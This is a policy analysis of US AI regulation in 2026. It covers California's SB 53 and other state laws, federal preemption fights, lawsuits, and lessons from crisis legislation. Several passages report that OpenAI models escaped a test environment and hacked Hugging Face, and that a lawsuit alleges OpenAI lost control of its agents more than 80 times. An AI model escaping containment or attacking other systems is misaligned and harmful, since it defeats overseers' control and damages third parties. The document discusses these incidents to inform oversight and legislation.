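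xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is a better test. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, finds that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a "barebones" framework that describes its practices in cursory and general terms. California has no realistic way to demand more. A state law that sets no minimum standard can therefore make every company publish something, but it won't bring the least careful companies up to the level of the others.

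The Illinois audit requirement might have been a cleaner test, since most companies had not already promised yearly audits. But it starts in 2028, and the White House has told developers to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. If audits are routine by 2028, it will be hard to tell whether Illinois or the White House was responsible.

California's influence on other governments is much clearer. New York and Illinois took most of their definitions and thresholds from SB 53, and Bullock points out that some transparency provisions in Obernolte and Trahan's June draft follow SB 53 almost word for word. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, describes the law partly as a way to produce evidence for later legislation, including federal law, and the law has done rather well by that measure.

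Developers also became more willing to accept state rules. In 2025 OpenAI and the Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 53, and OpenAI argued for a national policy. Anthropic also preferred federal rules but supported the bill because AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington," according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. In September 2026 Newsom signed two more bills. SB 813 sets criteria for approving independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 bars unregistered people from carrying out certain AI audits from 2029. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI backed both and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements, while the software trade group BSA objected that California was adding to fragmentation.

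### Enforcement so far

SB 53 faced its most serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI models in internal testing reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. SB 53 mostly requires reports of incidents that involve death or injury, or of dangerous deception by a model outside a test. This attack began inside a test, and no one reported an injury.

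OpenAI itself disclosed the July hack, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that none of these incidents triggered California's SB 53. OpenAI then asked the state to extend the law to models still in training, but only for conduct that could bypass another party's security and expose its confidential information. A company could apparently have hidden the July hack legally, which is a serious gap in a law about catastrophic risk.

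At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta has not announced a penalty under the law, but he has opened an investigation into incidents involving OpenAI's models and subpoenaed the company in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

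On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and failed to follow its own internal policies. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major lab has identified, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026).

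Bonta probably chose the older laws because they allow a court to order a company to change its conduct, while SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. The fines are also small for companies of this size. Even if OpenAI had illegally failed to report 80 incidents, the maximum fine would have been $80 million.

Attorneys general in other states have used general laws too. In June, Florida, whose attorney general is a Republican, became the first state to sue OpenAI, over harm to ChatGPT users, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Pennsylvania, which has divided government and no frontier AI law, was one of 15 states that demanded answers from OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack, according to its attorney general's office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Most federal preemption proposals leave general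 laws alone, so under them states would keep some power over AI companies even without AI statutes.

### The moratorium that the Senate struck

In May 2025 House Republicans included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws in their budget reconciliation bill. Senate Republicans made the moratorium a condition on federal broadband money to satisfy the Byrd rule. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a shorter version with Ted Cruz and then turned against it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium.

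The 99 votes to remove the moratorium greatly overstate the opposition to preemption. Once the compromise collapsed, the moratorium was going to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The moratorium also offered the states no federal rules in exchange, so many of those 99 senators might support a bill that displaced state laws and set a national standard.

The episode showed that preemption divides Republicans. Blackburn wanted to protect Tennessee's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices, and other Republicans worried about state child safety laws. A second attempt, in the annual defense act, failed that December. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the administration's later efforts also met resistance from some of the president's supporters.

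### What an executive order can do to a state law

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The order directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, which the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) created on 9 January. It also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by 11 March and withhold some broadband money from states that had them.

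The order did not cancel or suspend any state law. Only the Constitution, treaties, acts of Congress and agency rules authorized by Congress can override state law. An executive order tells federal officials what to do, but they still need some other legal basis to stop a state. According to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, the Commerce Department identifies a law, the Justice Department sues, and a judge has to grant an injunction. Until then, companies must obey the state law.

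Two Supreme Court cases about California pork laws show how much an act of Congress can strengthen a challenge to a state law. In 2012 the Court struck down a ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk, because Congress had barred states from adding to federal slaughterhouse rules. In 2023 the Court rejected a challenge to a ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states. Congress had passed no law displacing that ban, so the pork producers had to rely on the Constitution's commerce clause alone.

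A suit against SB 53 today would resemble the 2023 case. The federal government would have to show that the act burdens interstate commerce too heavily, violates the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak, or conflicts with an existing federal law. Some of these arguments might work against particular provisions, but none is as simple as citing a preemption clause.

The order can still affect states through money and pressure. The broadband program is worth $42.5 billion, and a state that depends on it might hesitate to pass an AI law. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over the condition on broadband funding. The president's power to attach conditions to money that Congress has already appropriated is doubtful unless Congress allowed for them.

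### The lawsuits since December 2025

xAI has brought the main cases. Its first suit, filed in late December 2025, attacked a California law that makes companies summarize their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported that the company called the law a threat to its trade secrets.

In April 2026 xAI sued Colorado over a law against algorithmic discrimination, meaning automated decisions that disfavor people because of traits such as race or sex. The Justice Department asked to join the suit, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Proskauer believed this was the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to its *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until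 the court decided whether to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

Colorado's legislature then replaced the law with a milder one. In July a federal proposal still targeted the repealed version, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. In August the Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on tools that make fake nude images of real people, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

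None of these suits concerns a frontier safety law, possibly because the largest developers now accept those laws, so the government would have few companies willing to testify about the burden. The administration would also find it awkward to attack Illinois for requiring outside audits, since it demands them itself.

### From a freeze to a floor

The June draft proposed narrower preemption than the 2025 moratorium. It would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It would exempt generally applicable laws and laws covering activities after a model's release. A document from Trahan's office described the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as "federalized," Roll Call reported, though the text did not distinguish this from preemption.

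Bullock argues that the clause would reach much further than those three laws. The draft defined development to include setting training goals, changing a model's parameters and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. Courts would probably look at what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did in the 2012 pork case. If they did, Bullock thinks the clause would almost certainly displace part of a Texas law against systems built to produce child sexual abuse material, and might displace many state laws on chatbots and children. The clause is therefore a problem for Republican states as well as Democratic ones.

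Suppose that in 2027 Illinois strengthened its act, so that the state rather than the developer chose the auditor, and the auditor had to approve a model's safeguards before its release. The different proposals would treat that rule as follows:

| Proposal | Treatment of state law | The stricter Illinois audit rule |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, 2025 | No enforcement of laws regulating AI models or systems for ten years | Unenforceable until 2035 |
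| Executive order, December 2025 | No direct effect | In force unless a court blocks it |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Displaces laws on model development for three years | Unenforceable for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Does not preserve stronger state laws | Displaced |
| FRONTIER Act revision, SAFE AI Act and MONITOR Act | Federal floor | In force alongside the federal rules |

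Illinois could not easily avoid the June clause by rewriting its rule. If it banned the sale of unaudited models in the state without mentioning how companies develop them, developers could comply only by having the audit before release, so a court could treat the ban as a rule about development. A rule requiring an audit that starts after release would have a better chance of surviving.

Some supporters of safety rules might still accept a federal ceiling on state rules because the June draft had stronger audit requirements than the current Illinois act. If the draft became law on 1 July 2027, its freeze on state rules would last until 1 July 2030. From January 2028 until then, Illinois would have required about two or three audits of each large developer. The federal draft would have required about five, one every six months, and had licensed auditors judge whether a company's safeguards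 were adequate.

Bullock also doubts that Illinois could run a good audit system alone. Developers would choose and pay their own auditors, who would have an incentive to be lenient, and the state act gives no agency explicit power to write rules for auditors. The June draft would have let a federal agency set standards and revoke licenses. California's auditor registry may address part of this problem, but it is not required until 2029.

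The federal law would end the state audits when it took effect, and nothing would replace them if federal officials never licensed an auditor. Congress could avoid this by displacing each state duty only when the matching federal duty begins.

Under federal floors, companies may also have to satisfy several regulators that require the same thing in different formats. California's SB 53 could reduce this duplication because it allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. States could do the same for audits and keep their own rules as a fallback.

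(The states themselves do not always favor leaving room for stricter local rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois act bars local governments from regulating AI, and SB 53 displaces some local rules as well.)

### How long the state laws might last

A change of governor is a limited threat to the statutes. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor cannot repeal SB 53 without the legislature. The attorney general, who enforces the act, is elected separately, as in New York and Illinois. But the next governor will control the Office of Emergency Services and could take a narrow view of which incidents companies must report.

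Newsom's most ambitious plans are less secure than SB 53 because a new governor could drop them unless the legislature wrote them into law. On 18 September he ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Two months later his office announced next steps toward mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

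State legislatures have no 60-vote threshold protecting existing statutes, so they can weaken a law as easily as they passed it. Colorado weakened its discrimination law under full Democratic control, but that law affected employers, banks, insurers and other businesses across the state, all of which had reason to lobby against it. The frontier laws affect only a handful of companies, and at least two of the largest have supported state legislation. Democrats have also controlled California since 2011 and the other two states since 2019. California, at least, seems more likely to strengthen its law than to repeal it, because SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year and the July hack exposed an obvious gap in the law.

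These laws lack the protection against weakening amendments that California voters gave the state's privacy law. SB 53 also has no dedicated agency. An emergency office, a technology department and the attorney general carry it out, and none of them would lose much if Congress preempted it. New York's law has a dedicated office, which might oppose preemption more strongly.

Congress poses the biggest risk to the state laws, but the three states are fairly well placed to resist it. They have 95 of the 435 House seats and six senators, all of whom will be Democrats in January. Hakeem Jeffries and Chuck Schumer, who led the party in the two chambers going into the election, both represent New York. In 2022, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi of California stopped a federal privacy bill that would have displaced her state's law.

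Preemption is the easiest concession for Democrats to offer in exchange for Republican votes and Trump's signature. Trump opposes state AI laws, so he has little reason to sign a bill that adds federal requirements and leaves all the state ones in place, unless an AI incident makes refusing politically damaging.

If Democrats make the trade, the length of the preemption may matter as much as its scope. A state law that Congress preempts for three years normally stays on the books and can take effect again afterwards. Permanent preemption would be as hard to repeal as any other federal statute, and if the federal duties that justified it went unenforced, states could not fill the gap. Congress could reduce that risk by making the preemption lapse automatically if the federal audits stop.

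## Legislation after a crisis

A disaster could change the bargaining over state laws and the rest of an AI bill within weeks. Some supporters of regulation expect nothing to pass without one. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said in the Associated Press's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Congress has passed major laws after crises under divided government, often by very large margins. But in 2026 an AI system escaped from a test and attacked another company, the heads of the largest developers asked for oversight, and Congress still left for the election without passing a law in response.

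### Crisis laws and laws that only follow an incident

Most laws on a dangerous technology come after some incident, so the order of events is weak evidence that the incident caused the law. A law is crisis-driven if an event changed what the pivotal voters would accept, or what leaders would schedule, and the law would not have passed at about that time without the event. The best check is where the bill stood the day before the event. In 2015, the House had already passed its cybersecurity information-sharing bills when the government disclosed the theft of its personnel records, so that law was mostly not crisis-driven. The cyber incident-reporting law of 2022, passed ten months after the Colonial Pipeline attack, was partly crisis-driven.

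People often use "crisis" more loosely. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, says the parties cooperate most often in a crisis and cites three laws from 2021 and 2022, on infrastructure, computer chips and guns. Only the gun law fits the narrower definition. President Biden signed it 32 days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Democrats also controlled the House, the Senate and the White House when all three passed, so these laws are weak evidence about 2027.

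### Why long delays end suddenly

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, draws on 247 interviews with people involved in federal health and transportation policy in the late 1970s. It describes three "streams" that run mostly separately: the problems people worry about, the proposals specialists are working on, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. Now and then the three come together and open what Kingdon called a policy window. Windows close quickly, because attention moves elsewhere or officials feel they have dealt with the matter. That leaves too little time to develop a new policy, so Congress tends to use a proposal that already exists.

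In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which can open policy windows. These are sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that their effect depended heavily on who was ready to use them. After earthquakes, engineers and seismologists had proposals to promote. Hurricanes did comparable damage, but no similar group promoted proposals after them, and they changed policy less. Nuclear power had organized supporters and opponents, and an accident mostly intensified the argument between them. AI looks increasingly like nuclear power, with well-funded political committees on both sides.

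In 1993, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones called the broader pattern punctuated equilibrium, borrowing the term from evolutionary biology. Policy barely changes for long periods and then changes a great deal at once. A program whose budget grows 5 percent a year for ten years ends up the same size as one that stays flat for nine years and jumps 63 percent in the tenth, but only the second shows the pattern.

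In a 2023 article, Clare Brock and Daniel Mallinson used budgets and public laws from 1948 to 2020 to test whether the pattern has become stronger. They measured kurtosis, a statistic that rises when a set of changes contains many tiny ones and a few huge ones. Penn State's *Political polarization may slow legislation, make higher-stakes laws likelier* reports that as the parties moved apart, Congress passed fewer laws, but those it passed were larger and changed policy more. This is a correlation between polarization and kurtosis, which both rose over the same decades. They also measured kurtosis over overlapping five-year periods, so neighboring figures share four years of data, and the 73 years contain only about 14 separate periods.

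Krehbiel's model of pivotal voters suggests how a crisis could make stricter laws possible. In the earlier example, a disaster that moved the 67th senator from 0.5 to 3 on the ten-point scale would raise the strictest law that could survive a veto from just under 1 to just under 6.

### Five laws that followed disasters

The cybersecurity record contains no mandatory law passed under divided government after a serious attack, but other fields do have such laws. The table counts the days from each event to the president's signature.

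| Law | Party control | Event | Days | Final votes (Senate; House) | Built-in expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil Pollution Act, 1990 | Republican president, both chambers Democratic | *Exxon Valdez* oil spill | 512 | 99–0; 360–0 | None |
| USA PATRIOT Act, 2001 | Republican president and House, Democratic Senate | September 11 attacks | 45 | 98–1; 357–66 | Many surveillance powers, end of 2005 |
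| Sarbanes–Oxley Act, 2002 | Republican president and House, Democratic Senate | WorldCom fraud | 35 | 99–0; 423–3 | None |
| CARES Act, 2020 | Republican president and Senate, Democratic House | National emergency over Covid-19 | 14 | 96–0; voice vote | Most programs |
| Dodd–Frank Act, 2010 | Unified Democratic | Collapse of Lehman Brothers | 674 | 60–39; 237–192 | None |

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which a Democratic Congress passed and a Republican president signed, is the closest match to 2027 in party control. Congress had argued since the 1970s about who should pay for oil spills, and one of the main obstacles was whether a federal law should preempt stricter state laws. The deadlock broke after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. The act that George H. W. Bush signed 17 months later required double hulls on new tankers, raised the limits on what shipowners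 had to pay, and left state liability laws in place. It is still in force.

The PATRIOT Act, which expanded the government's power to investigate terrorism, passed much faster because the Justice Department had a draft ready eight days after the attacks. The draft included powers the department had wanted for years. The House Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a more cautious version, but Republican leaders replaced it with text closer to the Senate's before the House voted, and many members had little time to read the new version.

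Congress put an expiry date on 16 of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. One of the other two let investigators obtain business records, and the National Security Agency used it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. In 2014 a federal oversight board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which those records had made a concrete difference to the outcome. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, when the provision was due to expire again, and the provision itself lapsed in March 2020.

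Sarbanes–Oxley is the best precedent for regulating a powerful industry. Enron, an energy trading company that had hidden its debts, went bankrupt in December 2001. The Republican House passed a mild accounting bill in April, and Paul Sarbanes, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, wrote a tougher one. His committee approved it by 17 votes to 4 on 18 June 2002. A week later the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had misreported $3.8 billion in expenses. Republicans accepted the stronger version only after this second scandal, and George W. Bush signed a law that was mostly Sarbanes's bill at the end of July, 240 days after Enron's bankruptcy.

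The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a board to oversee companies' auditors, made chief executives certify their companies' accounts, and required companies to assess their own financial controls. Congress has since exempted many smaller companies from having those controls audited, but the rest of the act has mostly lasted for 24 years. Fees on public companies and brokers pay for the board, so Congress does not have to fund it every year. In 2025 House Republicans tried to abolish the board through budget reconciliation, but the Senate parliamentarian found that the provision broke the Byrd rule.

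Pandemic relief in 2020 was mostly money, and Congress intended most of it to be temporary. An extra $600 a week for unemployed workers ended after four months. One part that lasted, an overhaul of how regulators approve over-the-counter medicines, had nothing to do with the emergency. The Senate had passed it as a separate bill three months earlier, so it was ready to add to the relief package.

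The CARES Act matters for AI legislation because almost unanimous support from Republicans and Democrats did not protect its safeguards. The act created a special inspector general to oversee the spending and report to Congress if agencies withheld information. When Donald Trump signed it, he issued a statement saying that he would not let the inspector general make such reports without presidential supervision. Within two weeks he had also replaced the acting inspector general whom colleagues had picked to lead a second oversight body.

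Dodd–Frank, which tightened the regulation of banks after the financial crisis, is the only one of the five that passed under unified government, and it was the slowest and most partisan. Bush and a Democratic Congress had taken 18 days to enact the bank rescue of October 2008, and after that there was no deadline for regulating the banks. Dodd–Frank's main structure remains in force, although Congress loosened it in a 2014 spending bill and a bipartisan act of 2018, and in 2025 Republicans cut the funding of the consumer protection bureau it had created.

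These five cases suggest that the speed of legislation depends less on party control than on whether doing nothing looks intolerable and whether somebody has finished a bill. But all five are successes. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The following April, under divided government, a bipartisan amendment to expand background checks got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed, even though the president had campaigned hard for it and public support was very high. Terrible and visible harm is evidently not enough when organized opponents already have enough senators to block a bill.

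### Whether hurried laws choose bad remedies

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, made the best-known case against crisis lawmaking in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005). She reviewed research on several of the act's requirements, such as the ban on auditors selling certain other services to the companies they audit, and found that most studies gave little reason to expect the requirements to improve companies' accounts. Romano argued that advocates had promoted these ideas for years and that the accounting scandals allowed them to pass with little debate. She first proposed making the requirements optional. In later work on financial regulation, she proposed that crisis laws expire after a few years unless Congress reviewed and renewed them.

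The costs partly supported her argument. The Securities and Exchange Commission estimated that the rule on financial controls would cost the average company about $91,000 a year, not counting the auditor's fee. Large companies reported spending several million dollars in the first year.

John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed a decade of research on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2014 and reached a more favorable view. They found that compliance costs had fallen over time and that the evidence did not support the worst predictions about companies leaving American stock markets, but that nobody could measure the law's net effect with much confidence.

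John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, responded to Romano with a political argument. He argued that investors are numerous and disorganized while the financial industry is concentrated and always present, so investors win only when a crisis has angered the public. In calmer times, the industry would write the legislation. On this view, an automatic expiry date favors the industry, because renewal would come up after the public had stopped paying attention.

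Coffee's argument fits frontier AI well, since the same imbalance exists between a few developers and the public. But the phone records program supports Romano. Congress had hurriedly chosen a poor remedy, and the expiry date forced it to reconsider it. The two positions conflict less if bills are drafted carefully before a crisis, because a hurried vote on a good draft avoids much of what Romano objects to.

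### From the July escape to the September recess

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to the police without knowing whose models were responsible. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the breach was serious but had limited immediate consequences, and that observers considered it the first real case of the loss of control researchers had long feared. An OpenAI employee cited in the article said related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while.

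The OpenAI incident was a focusing event by Birkland's definition, but only because it revealed the possibility of greater harm. The White House was monitoring the matter (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). The first effects on Congress were small. A month after the disclosure, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containing models to the bill and had asked for a committee vote in September.

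The real push came in September, and warnings rather than a new accident set it off. Current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that their own products might threaten human existence. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk then called for more government oversight. On 10 September a bipartisan Senate bill looked possible within a week, according to Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. One day later Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, was describing a dispute over how far the bill should go. Members had at least five proposals to choose from:

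| Proposal | Main sponsors | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Mandatory federal testing program |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | Warner (D), Schatz (D) | AI Safety Board with binding standards |
| Senate negotiations, no published text | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D), Cruz (R) | Possibly a duty to take reasonable care |
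| Senate "kill switch" bill | Kennedy (R) | Developers must be able to shut systems down |
| House "kill switch" bill | Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | The same, plus federal power to order a shutdown |

Bernie Sanders also wanted to ban superintelligence outright, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had the most complete bill because they had introduced it in September 2025. They wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote and cited the recent hacking as proof that industry's own evaluations were not enough. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to take part in an Energy Department testing program. They would have to hand over a model's code, training data and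 weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) on request. A company that refused could not release the model and would pay at least $1 million a day. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill carries a large penalty but gives the government only narrow power over releases. A company would have to take part in the testing, but it could release its model whatever the results. The energy secretary could propose a new definition of the computing threshold, but only Congress could approve it. The secretary would also have to prepare options for stopping a dangerous superintelligence, possibly including nationalization, which is an unusual idea for a Republican senator to sponsor.

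Warner's bill would go further in daily practice by creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Developers would give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security were in immediate danger. *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (Curi, 2026) reports that Warner's earlier bill, announced the day OpenAI disclosed the escape, would have made testing mandatory but left incident reporting voluntary. Warner took a stricter position on reporting after ten weeks of alarm.

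On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the new bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz objected. He thought the bill gave too much authority to the board and the department, preferred a role for "independent judges," and wanted any federal standard to deal with the patchwork of state laws (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). The Senate then left, and Warner expected Congress to stay away until after the election (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). The House had left earlier in the month, although some Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until it passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026).

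### Why the alarm did not produce a law

Opposition from Trump and Johnson was probably the biggest reason. Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Johnson said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). In 2001, 2002 and 2020 the president had wanted a law, though not always the one that passed. In 2026 the White House had a substitute for a law, the voluntary accord that executives signed the day Cruz objected.

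John Thune, the Republican leader, was still working with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a bill about catastrophic risks that might have won enough support to pass. One idea was to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was outside the talks and opposed a light-touch bill. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

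Lawmakers disagreed within both parties as well as between them, and Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, describes them as "all over the map." John Kennedy of Louisiana proposed a kill switch partly because he thought anything broader was "impossible" before the election and unlikely in the weeks after it, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*. By the last week of September, the only measure with a plausible chance of passing concerned electricity costs, News From The States reported in *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026).

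Timing made this worse. The House left about a week after the executives spoke out, and the Senate, with just days left, could pass a bill only if no senator objected. But Congress partly controls its calendar, and it stayed in session in October 2001 because its members thought they had to. Schatz said that the Senate should return if an AI catastrophe happened before the election, which implies that he did not consider the July escape one.

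The events of September 2026 are also limited evidence about divided government, because Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency. From January, Johnson and Cruz will no longer control the schedule, and a single senator's objection will only delay a majority that has time for cloture. The president will still be opposed, legislation will still need Republican votes, and the dispute over state laws will remain.

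### What kind of event would be enough

Deaths or very large losses that people can see would most improve the chances of legislation. The July escape harmed a company that few voters had heard of, and experts were alarmed by what the models might do next time, which voters can't easily picture. Financial losses can be enough without deaths. Congress passed Sarbanes–Oxley after Enron and WorldCom wiped out jobs and retirement savings across the country.

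The public would also need to know whom to blame. Suppose an AI-assisted attack shut down hospitals in several states and patients died. If investigators traced it to criminals using a foreign model that anyone can download, Congress might pass sanctions or hospital security rules and leave American developers alone. If the attacker were an American company's own model that had escaped from a test, frontier AI rules would be the obvious response. In July, Hugging Face learned which company was responsible only because OpenAI said so. Incident-reporting laws therefore do more than inform regulators, because without them a disaster may never become a focusing event for AI.

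Legislators can control whether a finished bill with supporters in both parties is ready when a crisis comes. They lacked one in September, but the drafts of November and December give a Democratic Congress much more to choose from. Committee approval would also help. The Senate could take up Sarbanes's bill as soon as WorldCom admitted its accounting fraud because the bill had already been through committee.

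Trump's reaction is the hardest condition to predict. Every Senate vote in the table except the one on Dodd–Frank was large enough to override a veto, but the presidents at the time were willing to sign, and some Republicans would vote differently if Trump were not. Bush's example is encouraging because he disliked heavy regulation but signed Sarbanes's bill once opposing it had become politically damaging. Trump faces no further election, though his party does in 2028.

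Crises would not be a dependable route to AI safety legislation even if a disaster were likely. If the chance of an AI accident bad enough that Congress might act were 10 percent each year, the chance of at least one in the two years before the next presidential term would be 19 percent. If half of such accidents led to a law, the chance of a crisis law in that period would be about 10 percent. The figure would be higher if AI accidents became much more common as models improved, but nobody has good evidence for either accident rate.

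### The risk of the wrong remedy

A law written after one accident tends to address only that accident, and may fail to do even that. Two of the September proposals centered on a kill switch, which is of little use until somebody knows to press it. The models in July worked through a weekend, which suggests that OpenAI took some time to notice them, and the employee who spoke to *Time* said the company did not by default monitor the system it used for evaluations. A duty to monitor models during testing would have addressed the July accident more directly.

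The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has a similar gap. It bars companies from releasing a model outside their own custody unless they take part in the testing program, but the July models escaped before any release. The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario to include any system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended, which would cover the escape but also a good deal of ordinary faulty software. Testers could study such behavior, but the bill does not require developers to report it when it happens.

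A different disaster would lead to a different law. After an attack with an engineered virus, Congress might regulate AI models' biological knowledge and the companies that sell synthetic DNA, but do nothing about models that hack. In a rushed negotiation, Democrats might also accept preemption of state laws as a minor concession in return for federal action, and discover only later how many laws it covered.

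General duties would be less exposed to this problem than specific ones. Audits, incident reports, whistleblower protection and a power to stop a dangerous model would be useful after almost any accident, and the existing drafts overlap most on these measures. Congress could write the technical rules later. It could also address Romano's concern without creating the risk that worries Coffee, by requiring an outside review after two years and guaranteeing a floor vote on the amendments the review recommended. The law would stay in force if Congress did nothing, so 41 senators could not end it by blocking its renewal.

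## Executive action and congressional investigations without a new law

Since June 2026, the Trump administration has reviewed new AI models before their release, made one company withdraw two of them, and persuaded six companies to promise outside safety audits, all without a new law. From January, Democrats will be able to use their committees to investigate both the companies and the agencies, which requires neither 60 votes nor the president's signature.

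### Why presidents act alone

According to the Miller Center, recent presidents act unilaterally because they have little leverage over the other party. Most of their opponents in Congress represent places that voted against the president, and voters there want obstruction. An executive order at least shows the president's supporters that he is fighting, and if a court blocks it, he can blame the judges.

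The essay gives five examples of executive action: Barack Obama's protections for immigrants who arrived as children and limits on power plant emissions, Donald Trump's use of military money for a border wall, and Joe Biden's vaccine mandate and student loan relief. Courts restricted or overturned all five. Biden took both of his actions while his party controlled Congress, so the Senate's 60-vote threshold can push a president toward executive action even without an opposition majority.

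William Howell's *Power without Persuasion* (2003) extends the model of pivotal voters to presidential orders. In the earlier example, the president favors 1 on the ten-point scale, the 67th senator favors 3, and policy is at 5, where Congress cannot move it. Suppose the president can change it by order. If he moves it to 1, the 67th senator will support any bill between 1 and 5, so the majority can override his veto and set policy just under 5. If he stops at 3, no bill passes, and he has moved policy two points without a vote in Congress.

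The theory implies that presidents gain the most from executive orders when Congress is deadlocked, but studies differ on whether presidents issue more orders under divided government. Howell found that they issued fewer significant orders under divided government after the Second World War. Jeffrey Fine and Adam Warber, in *Circumventing Adversity* (2012), separated major policy orders from routine and symbolic ones and found that presidents issued more major orders when they faced an opposition Congress.

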